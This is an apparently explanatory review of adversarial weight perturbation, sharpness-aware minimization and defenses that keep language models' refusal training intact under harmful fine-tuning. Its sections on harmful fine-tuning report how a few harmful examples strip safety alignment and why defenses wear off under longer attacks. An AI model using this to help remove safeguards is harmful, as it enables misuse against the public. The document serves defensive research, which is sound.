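# Adversarial weight perturbation, sharpness-aware training and alignment that resists harmful fine-tuning

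## Altered inputs, altered weights and harmful fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output from its input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt, and its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A small, well-chosen change to either can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In adversarial training, researchers search for the worst such change within a set limit and train the network to give the right answer anyway. They applied this method first to the inputs of image classifiers, later to the weights, and more recently to language models, so that a model keeps refusing harmful requests after someone else trains it further.

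### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

Training aims to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Classifiers and language models mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label or the correct next word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights w a small step against the gradient, w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient on a small batch of examples and η is the learning rate. One pass through the training data is an epoch.

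Fine-tuning resumes this process from a network that somebody has already trained, usually on a much smaller dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δw to the existing weights:

$$\min_{\Delta w}\ \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ w+\Delta w)$$

Here u is a user's message, s is the system prompt that precedes it, and a is the answer the fine-tuner wants. The formula expresses fine-tuning as a weight perturbation and places no limit on its size.

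Full-parameter fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition BA, the product of one tall, thin matrix and one short, wide one. The dimension they share is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, under 2% of the total. The rank limits the directions in which W can change, but not the size of the change.

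### The worst small change to an input

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that changes too small to see can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. If a unit multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of size 0.1 and adds up the results, shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 0.1. They argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

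Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, holding the weights fixed, and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w,x,y))$$

With ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered by FGSM. Training on clean and altered digits together cut that to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates on FGSM examples of 86.2% and 90.4% for the two kinds of noise tested. This difference is the basic reason for training on worst-case changes instead of random ones.

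Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form that later work has mostly kept:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the change δ that most increases the loss on a given example without moving any pixel by more than ε. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered examples. If the outer problem reached a loss near zero, no permitted change could fool the network on those examples, whatever algorithm the attacker used. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network.

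FGSM approximates the solution to the inner problem in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the result back into the permitted box if it has left. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The clustering is decent evidence for this on the networks they tried, but it doesn't prove it.

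The number of steps mattered a great deal in both training and testing. When they trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Their PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With ε at 8 out of 255 brightness levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Later methods have improved on these 2017 figures.

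### The worst small change to the weights

Moving the perturbation from the input to the weights leaves the shape of the problem alone:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\delta)$$

L is now the loss over the training data, and ρ is the perturbation budget, the greatest length that δ may have. Subtracting the loss at the unperturbed weights gives the sharpness:

$$\mathrm{sharpness}_\rho(w)=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\delta)-L(w)$$

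Solving the min-max problem therefore means finding weights at which the loss plus the sharpness is small. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, but their aim was to train networks that do well on new data, not to defend against an attacker. They motivated the objective with a bound: with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ.

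An exact search for the worst δ is again out of reach, so they approximate. For a small δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w+\delta)\approx L(w)+g\cdot\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_w L(w)$$

L(w) does not depend on δ, which leaves the dot product g·δ to maximize. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it cannot exceed ‖g‖‖δ‖, hence cannot exceed ρ‖g‖, and it reaches that value when δ points along the gradient and uses the whole budget:

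$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad \text{predicted rise}=\rho\,\|g\|$$

If a network has two weights, a gradient g = (3, 4) and a budget ρ = 0.1, the gradient has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so δ* = 0.1 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.06, 0.08). The predicted rise in loss is 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. For a step of the same length at right angles to the gradient, such as (−0.08, 0.06), the predicted rise is zero.

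FGSM solves the same problem but limits the change to each coordinate separately. The best choice is then to move every coordinate by the full amount, here (0.1, 0.1), for a predicted rise of 0.7. Reversing the sign gives a training step. If g is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, the step (−0.06, −0.08) lowers that loss fastest, by a predicted 0.5. Several defenses use this step to simulate an attacker.

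The estimate ignores curvature. If the loss in the example curved upward with a second derivative of 20 in every direction, the true rise would be 0.5 + ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.6. At an exact minimum, the gradient is zero and the formula gives no direction, however sharply the loss rises around it. In practice, g comes from a small batch of examples and is rarely zero. The one-step version works well enough that Foret and colleagues based sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a widely applicable training algorithm, on it.

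*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes two differences between changing inputs and changing weights. An attack on inputs can choose a separate δ for every image, whereas a change to the weights affects all examples at once, so its worst case is a worst case for the whole dataset. Weights also lack a fixed scale, because in a network with ReLU units (which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero), multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. The same ρ can therefore be a large or small change depending on an arbitrary choice of scale, so the paper's method limits the change to each layer to a fraction of that layer's own size.

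### Harmful fine-tuning

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests in an alignment stage, often by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo this training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on 10 harmful examples for five epochs, which cost under 20 cents. The share of their 330 test instructions that received the most harmful grade of answer, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples (five gradient steps) and to 80.3% with 50 examples.

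Fine-tuning on ordinary data also raised the rate. One epoch on Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset with no harmful intent, increased it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Both models are now out of date, and OpenAI, which learned of the results before publication, may have changed its service. But newer models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 still have this weakness, and researchers in 2026 are still working on defenses.

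A jailbreak attacks a model's input, using a prompt to get past the model's refusals without changing its weights. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from fine-tuning on this basis, since someone who fine-tunes a model can alter its weights.

Harmful fine-tuning changes both the alignment loss, which is the prediction loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, and the harmful loss, which is the prediction loss on harmful answers to those prompts. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) brings together experiments on Llama2-7B in which fine-tuning on harmful data raised the alignment loss and lowered the harmful loss, including on harmful examples not used in the fine-tuning. The model becomes less likely to give the safe answers and more likely to give the harmful ones. Defenses differ in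 which of these two changes they try to prevent.

### Who controls the training

The literature considers two settings. In a fine-tuning service, a user uploads data and the provider does the training. In their survey, Huang and colleagues assume that a share p of this data is harmful, possibly because the user is malicious or never checked it. With openly released weights, an attacker downloads the model and trains it on their own machines. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) note in *A Few Steps Further* that this attacker chooses everything about the training, including when to stop.

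| | Fine-tuning service | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The user supplies it; the provider can filter it or add to it | The attacker |
| Loss, optimizer, learning rate | The provider | The attacker |
| Number of steps | The provider, sometimes with a setting for the user | The attacker |
| When a defender can act | Before, during and after fine-tuning | Before release only |
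| Where the finished model runs | The provider's servers | Wherever the attacker likes |

The only training setting Qi and colleagues could change in OpenAI's service was the number of epochs. *Surgery* (2026) holds the provider fully responsible for the finished model's safety because the model stays on the provider's servers. The defenses *Vaccine* (2024) and *Antibody* (2026) also assume that customers fine-tune models through a provider's service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that keeping weights private does not by itself solve the problem, because any closed model that customers can fine-tune is also at risk.

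The clean division between user and provider is becoming less realistic. OpenAI, the standard example of a provider in these papers, is ending self-serve fine-tuning. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the platform no longer accepts new users, and a company notice in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives existing customers until January 6, 2027 to run training jobs. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a hosted service in which the user supplies the data, training code, loss and rewards. The provider owns the hardware, but the user makes most of the choices that the service setting reserves for the provider. A defense that relies on the provider's choice of loss or optimizer would need rethinking for such a service.

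*Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies an intermediate kind of release, in which anyone can train most of the weights but a small, safety-critical part stays frozen or encrypted. The attacker still controls all training of the exposed part, including the data and the optimizer.

### Why defend at the alignment stage

*SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, groups them by when they act. Alignment-stage methods harden the model before users fine-tune it. Fine-tuning-stage methods change the user's training run, for example by filtering the data or adding examples of refusals. Post-tuning methods try to repair the model afterwards.

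Developers of open-weight models have to build in defenses before release, because they have no access to the later stages. Qi and colleagues found that mixing 100 safety examples into their 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of most-harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. That is a large effect for so little extra data, and a provider could make it compulsory, but someone who has downloaded the weights would leave the safety examples out.

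Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Booster* that a fine-tuning service has to repeat any extra computation during or after fine-tuning for every customer's request, whereas it can align a model once and use that model for any number of requests. Repeating the full alignment after each job would also be expensive, and it could damage the fine-tuning the customer paid for.

The defender must prepare for an attack that has not happened yet. Researchers usually assume that the defender has an alignment dataset, which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, and, for many methods, a harmful dataset, which pairs such prompts with harmful answers. Both are easy to get from public collections such as BeaverTails. A fair test keeps the defender's harmful examples separate from the attacker's, but in practice the two often come from the same collection, which probably makes the defense look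 somewhat better than it is.

In the service setting, the provider's choices can also contribute to a defense's apparent success. The survey's fine-tuning experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, partly because earlier observations showed that a rate this small keeps the harmful score from rising much. A low rate is a sensible policy for a provider, but it means that a good result in this setting reflects both the defense and the learning rate. An attacker who has the weights can choose a higher rate.

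### Measuring harm and usefulness

The harmful score is the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a classifier marks unsafe. In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model 1,000 unseen harmful instructions from BeaverTails and ran its answers through a moderation model. The attack success rate, a nearly identical measure, is the share of harmful prompts for which the attacked model gives an answer judged harmful. Some papers judge answers with a moderation model, some ask GPT-4 for a grade from 1 to 5, and some only search the answer for set phrases, so the same score in two papers need not mean that the models are equally dangerous.

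The third measure is accuracy on the user's own task, which the literature calls fine-tune accuracy. The user might want a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the measure is then the percentage of test reviews that it labels correctly. Without it, a defense could get a perfect harmful score by wrecking the model. Accuracy also gives no warning of an attack. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an SFT-aligned Llama2-7B, with no added defense, on 1,000 film-review examples, these were the results as they replaced more of the data with harmful examples:

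| Share of harmful data | Harmful score | Accuracy on the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 81.5% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 92.9% |

A customer who checked only the film reviews would have noticed nothing wrong.

A provider wants accuracy to stay high because honest customers need it. With open weights, Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model is both harmful and still capable, so a defense also works if it makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. Accuracy on one narrow task does not measure that ability, so tests in the open-weight setting need to measure general capability after the attack.

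### The attacker's budget

The image experiments limit changes to ε so that the altered picture should still look the same to a person. Without some limit the problem makes no sense because, as Mądry and colleagues note, anyone who can shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture uniformly gray. Training with such a limit gives only local protection. Their digit classifier, trained with ε = 0.3, kept its accuracy up to about that value and lost it sharply soon after.

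A person who holds the weights has no such reason to keep changes small. The budget ρ limits the perturbations used in the defender's training, not the changes an attacker can make. Someone who takes 100 steps of length 0.1 in roughly the same direction ends up about 10 away from the original weights, 100 times the budget in the worked example. Zloczower and colleagues therefore adopt a check that Carlini and colleagues recommended for attacks on inputs, which is to double the number of attack steps and see whether the success rate rises. The reasoning is that most attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. In Zloczower and colleagues' tests, the protection mostly wore off as training continued.

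Some defenses of open weights can still be useful, because an attacker needs computation and data, and too much training can damage the abilities that made the model worth attacking. *Gradient Immunity* adds that an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model, which would make protecting the released one less relevant. A useful defense would have to raise the resources needed for an attack towards those needed to train a separate model, and 10 examples and five gradient steps are far below that level.

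## Adversarial weight perturbation in image classifiers

Adversarial training protects a network much better on the images it trained on than on new ones. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs. At the end of training, it classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. This robust generalization gap of 41 percentage points compares with a gap of less than 10 points in ordinary training on clean images. Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network under a worst-case change to its weights as well as the usual worst-case change to its inputs.

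### Robust overfitting

Much of the gap opens late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the robust test error, the share of attacked test images that the network gets wrong. This error was lowest, at 43.2%, soon after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried. The worst cases were on ImageNet, where extra training of one released network raised its robust test error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

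This rarely happens in ordinary training. Practitioners routinely train large networks to fit every training example, and accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or holds steady.

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that 1,000 such images were enough to pick a checkpoint almost as good as the best one in hindsight (46.9% error against 46.7%, for a PreAct ResNet-18). Some reported progress disappeared when plain PGD training was also stopped early. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had reported a robust test error of 43.4%, which many researchers saw as a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 42.3% on the same architecture. TRADES itself had relied on an early checkpoint,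 and its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the PreAct ResNet-18, but none beat early stopping. At the end of training, the robust test error was 55.2% with weight decay, 48.8% with cutout (which masks a patch of each image) and 49.1% with mixup (which blends pairs of images). Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labeled by another classifier, did clearly better than early stopping alone, at 40.2%. Larger networks were more robust overall but overfitted too. A new method therefore has to beat an early-stopped network, which is much harder than beating one left to overfit.

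### Plotting the loss around the weights

Researchers had long associated good generalization in ordinary training with flat regions of the loss landscape. Two earlier groups had looked for the same association in adversarial training and failed to find it. Wu and colleagues thought these groups had missed it because of how they drew their plots.

To draw one, pick a random direction d in weight space, move the weights along it by varying amounts α, and compute the loss on attacked images at each point:

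$$g(\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(w+\alpha d,\;x_i',\;y_i)$$

The maximum is inside the sum and depends on α. The earlier groups had generated adversarial images once, at the original weights, and reused them at every point along the line. But an image that fools the network at w is not the worst image for the network at w + αd, so the old plots underestimated the loss away from the center and made sharp landscapes look flat. Wu and colleagues ran PGD again at every point. To make networks with differently scaled weights comparable, they also rescaled each filter of d (one of the small weight patterns that make up a convolutional layer) to the length of the matching filter in w. Ten random directions gave curves of nearly the same shape.

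The new plots showed an association between the sharpness of the landscape and the size of the gap. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103. Before that, the landscape was flat and the gap small, and afterwards the landscape sharpened as the gap grew. With a cyclic learning rate schedule, the landscape stayed flat and the gap did not grow much until about epoch 175. This shared delay is better evidence than a single training run, in which any two things that worsen over time would correlate. The pattern also held for two other architectures, two other datasets and a different way of measuring the size of input changes.

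TRADES, early stopping, MART (which emphasizes misclassified images) and RST (which adds unlabeled images) all produced flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than plain adversarial training.

However, a small gap does not guarantee good test robustness, because test robustness equals training robustness minus the gap. Early stopping had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap of these methods, but not the best test robustness, because it ended training around epoch 100, when the network resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images. Wu and colleagues wanted to keep the landscape flat while training for the full 200 epochs.

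### One step of AWP

AWP puts one maximization around another:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(w+v,\;x_i',\;y_i)$$

Each image has its own altered version x′, while all images share one weight perturbation v. The subscript l marks a layer, and γ is the perturbation budget. On each batch of images, the default version does the following:

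1. Attack the inputs. Ten steps of PGD at the current weights w turn each image x into x′.
2. Perturb the weights. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered images and move every layer along its own part g_l of that gradient, using the layer's whole budget:

$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

3. Compute a new gradient on the same altered images, this time at w + v.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step with the gradient from w + v:

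$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+v)$$

Training removes the perturbation after each batch, so it affects the weights only through the gradient. If the loss rises steeply a short way from w, the gradient computed there pushes the weights away from the steep region.

With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have norm 20 can move by up to 0.1. Multiplying those weights by ten and shrinking the next layer's weights to compensate raises the limit to 1, whereas a fixed limit of 0.1 would allow only a tenth of the original relative change. Typical weight sizes also differ between layers, so a single fixed limit would be far too large for some layers and too small for others.

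AWP adds little computation relative to adversarial training. Ten PGD steps and one weight update need 11 gradient computations per batch, and AWP adds one more, an increase of about 9%. Measured training time rose by about 8%. Using 5 or 10 steps to find v instead of one made almost no difference to robustness, and alternating repeatedly between attacking the inputs and the weights added little for much more computation. The default method only approximates the objective, because it attacks the images at w and never updates them for w + v.

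### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for AWP to work. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error, on new data, of a network whose weights carry random noise u. Let ρ(w) be the share of attacked training images that the network gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\text{error on new data}]\ \le\ \rho(w)+\big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\big\}+4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\Big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\tfrac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

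P is a Gaussian distribution over weights, fixed before training, and the KL divergence measures how far the noisy trained weights are from it. If the noise grows in proportion to the weights, the last term is constant. The term in braces, which is the average rise in error under random noise, then bounds the generalization gap up to a constant. The average rise cannot exceed the worst-case rise, so they argued that lowering the worst-case rise, as AWP does, controls the bound.

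This argument motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. The bound applies to the network with noise added to its weights, not to the network someone would actually use. One gradient step finds only an approximate worst case, so the resulting loss isn't necessarily an upper limit. The last term is also enormous at the noise levels where AWP works. A PreAct ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and for noise 0.5% as long as the weight vector, the KL divergence is around 2 × 10¹¹. With the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the last term is then in the thousands. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about the error rate at this noise level.

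Another difficulty is that the term in braces averages over random noise. If the bound were the real explanation, training with random noise would be the more direct way to lower that term, but Wu and colleagues found in their experiments that random noise barely helped.

### Results on CIFAR-10

These are their results for a PreAct ResNet-18, with ε at 8 out of 255 and 20 steps of PGD at test time:

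| Training method | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% |
| With weight decay tuned for robustness | 51.60% | 47.37% | 81.05% |
| With cutout | 52.78% | 50.37% | 80.99% |
| With mixup | 52.87% | 49.76% | 78.76% |
| With AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 82.00% |

AWP improved the last checkpoint by 10.3 points, but early stopping alone would have gained 8.4. AWP's 2.6-point improvement to the best checkpoint is the fairer measure of what it adds, and no other method in the table improved that checkpoint by more than 0.1 points. AWP also nearly removed the need to choose a stopping time, since its best and last checkpoints differ by only 0.7 points. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.6 points, but on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it rose from 92.2%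 to 93.9%.

A harder test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. On larger WideResNet classifiers, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% for plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES, which also gained slightly in clean accuracy. For RST, which uses extra unlabeled images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose only half a point, from 59.53% to 60.05%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Extra data already reduces overfitting, which probably explains the smaller gain. These results put AWP first on the AutoAttack leaderboard in 2020, both with and without extra data.

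### Random noise and oversized perturbations

In the earlier experiments on handwritten digits, training on random pixel noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. Wu and colleagues found much the same for weights. They took a network already trained on attacked images and measured how much its loss rose under weight perturbations of different sizes. An adversarial perturbation with γ = 0.005 raised the loss a great deal. Random noise had an obvious effect only at γ = 1, when the noise in each layer had the same norm as the layer's weights.

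Random noise in the weights has little effect mostly because there are so many dimensions. With 11 million weights, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/3,300 with the gradient, so nearly all of the noise goes into directions that barely change the loss.

The same difference appeared in training. Random noise at γ = 0.3 or less barely changed the loss landscape or the robustness. At 0.6 and above, it flattened the landscape, but the network could no longer fit the attacked training images, and test robustness fell. Random noise at γ = 1 made the landscape about as flat as AWP did with a budget 200 times smaller.

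Two later papers qualify the conclusion about random noise. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) uses a Taylor expansion of Gaussian weight noise to smooth the training updates, which improved both robustness and clean accuracy. Random noise can therefore help when the training method makes better use of it. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) instead trains networks for low-power hardware, where their weights are subject to random errors. The adversarial objective of SAM beat every random-noise setting in the study when those errors were small, but it did poorly when they were large, partly because the gradients it relied on vanished.

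AWP works less well when γ is too large. At γ = 0.02, Wu and colleagues got the flattest loss landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robustness of the settings they plotted, but robustness fell on both. The useful range was roughly 0.001 to 0.005 across plain adversarial training and TRADES. A network can have a very flat landscape because it has learned little, so flatness alone is a poor target.

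### Does flatness cause the robustness?

The 2020 plots showed flatness only along random directions in weight space, although AWP trains against adversarial ones. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) measured sharpness for both random and adversarial weight perturbations. For average-case sharpness, they added random noise of up to half the norm of each layer's weights and took the mean rise in loss on attacked images. For worst-case sharpness, they took the largest rise they could find by perturbing the weights and attacking the images at the same time, with the weight perturbation kept under 0.1% of each layer's norm.

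Across many training methods, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. Worst-case sharpness, which AWP directly reduces, had a correlation of 0.54. Stutz and colleagues caution that the worst-case measure is sensitive to the chosen perturbation size. It is also noisy, since retraining their baseline changed it from 6.5 to 5.1. The weaker correlation may therefore be partly a measurement problem.

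The individual results are harder to fit to the idea that worst-case flatness produces robustness. Their main comparison used a ResNet-18 with no early stopping, and AutoAttack on 1,000 test images:

| Training method | Robust error, test | Robust error, training | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| AWP | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
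| AutoAugment | 54.0% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Weight clipping | 56.5% | 39.0% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |

AWP made the network flatter on both measures. But AutoAugment, which only applies more varied transformations to the training images, had a quarter of AWP's worst-case sharpness and about the same robustness. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident answers, matched AWP's worst-case sharpness but was hardly more robust than the baseline. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat regions, had the lowest average-case sharpness in the table, but its error was more than 4 points higher than AWP's.

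In the table, the gap was 52.1 points with plain adversarial training and 11.2 with AWP. Of this 40.9-point reduction, 32.4 points came from doing worse on the training images and only 8.5 from doing better on the test images. AutoAugment shows the same pattern. This looks more like the usual effect of strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training set too closely, than a special benefit of flat weights.

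With early stopping, AWP's advantage over plain adversarial training in these experiments shrank to one percentage point (53.6% error against 54.6%). That is a difference of ten images out of 1,000, too few to be strong evidence, although Wu and colleagues found a similar difference of 1.4 points under AutoAttack with their larger networks.

The AWP network's loss still looked very sharp when plotted along adversarial directions. The plot covered weight changes of up to 2.5% of each layer's length, five times the 0.5% budget that Wu and colleagues used for their larger networks, so it may show only that the protection is limited to small weight changes.

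Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, tested the mechanism more directly by changing which images AWP used. Robust overfitting disappeared when they computed the weight perturbation only from attacked images with a low loss. Using only high-loss images left the overfitting in place and made robustness worse, though these images should also have helped if resistance to weight perturbations were valuable in itself. Yu and colleagues also varied the perturbation size γ from an eighth of its usual value to eight times it, and found that large perturbations lowered even the best robustness reached during training. They concluded that AWP helps mainly by suppressing overfitting, and that a network forced to withstand large weight changes has less capacity left for resisting attacks on its inputs.

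Their own method therefore counts only images whose loss is at most 1.7, meaning that the network gives the correct label a probability of at least 18%. Early in training, few attacked images meet this condition, so the method seldom perturbs the weights. On a PreAct ResNet-18, the method's best robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 58.55%, compared with 55.54% for AWP.

That margin probably overstates the improvement. On a WideResNet with plain adversarial training, the new method beat AWP by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under the C&W attack, which compares the scores of the right and wrong classes instead of using the cross-entropy loss. The TRADES version's gains were more consistent, at 1.3 and 2.2 points. The experiments on low-loss and high-loss images are more important, because they make it hard to defend a simple causal explanation based on flatness.

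*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) gives another theoretical account, which bounds the same gap using flatness over the inputs, with the weights held fixed. On this account, adversarial training flattens the loss around each training image by memorizing it, while the loss around unseen images stays steep. This could explain robust overfitting without reference to the weight landscape. The two accounts are compatible, and neither bound shows which kind of flatness matters more.

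Current evidence suggests that AWP is an effective regularizer and that a sharpening loss landscape is a good warning sign of robust overfitting. There is less evidence that a flat loss landscape itself makes a network robust. Wu and colleagues also did not test AWP against attacks on the weights. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) reports that simply training on PGD attacks against the weights did not produce networks that withstood such attacks.

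### Later use and the current CIFAR-10 record

AWP no longer holds the CIFAR-10 record. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed its two entries in 33rd and 56th place, with robust accuracies of 60.04% and 56.17% at ε = 8/255. The leading network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), had 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained that network with the TRADES loss on 300 million synthetic images and averaged its weights over the course of training. Their published recipe does not include AWP. A network trained on so many different images has less opportunity to memorize any one of them, which may be why a method aimed at overfitting matters less.

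*MeanSparse* (2024), an entry on the leaderboard, modifies an already trained network to block small variations around the average value of each internal feature. Applied to the leading network, it raised the score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the unmodified network.

Further scaling would improve robustness slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and estimated that people score about the same, because the attack sometimes alters an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Reaching that level through scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network.

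Recent work uses AWP mainly as a component of other methods. *GRAPE* (2026) treats it as a representative way to stabilize adversarial training and combines the idea with a network that grows during training. *SAFE* (2026) applies it to brain-computer interfaces in federated learning, where each participant trains on their own recordings without sharing them. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) pairs it with TRADES and uses a single-step input attack to save computation.

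Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, adapted adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet using LoRA, and restricted the perturbation to low-rank matrices like those LoRA learns. Layers with higher estimated curvature got perturbations of higher rank. The resulting model classified 22.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 0% for WiSE-FT, a fine-tuning method that stays close to the original weights. Its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images was 57.0%, almost the same as CLIP's 57.4% before fine-tuning. The method also trains the model to keep its internal features stable under attack, so the results can't be attributed to AWP alone.

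Chopra and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights by 38% of their original norm, while their own method moved them by 9%. AWP usually limits its perturbation to 0.5% to 1% of the norm of each layer's weights. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but ordinary fine-tuning can evidently move a model far outside the region that AWP searches for the worst case.

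## Sharpness-aware minimization and robustness to altered inputs

AWP alters images and weights together, so its results don't show the effect of perturbing weights alone. Foret and colleagues published sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which perturbs only the weights, in the same year. They designed it to raise accuracy on ordinary new images. In later experiments, SAM also gave some resistance to altered inputs, but mainly against very small alterations, and much less than adversarial training gives.

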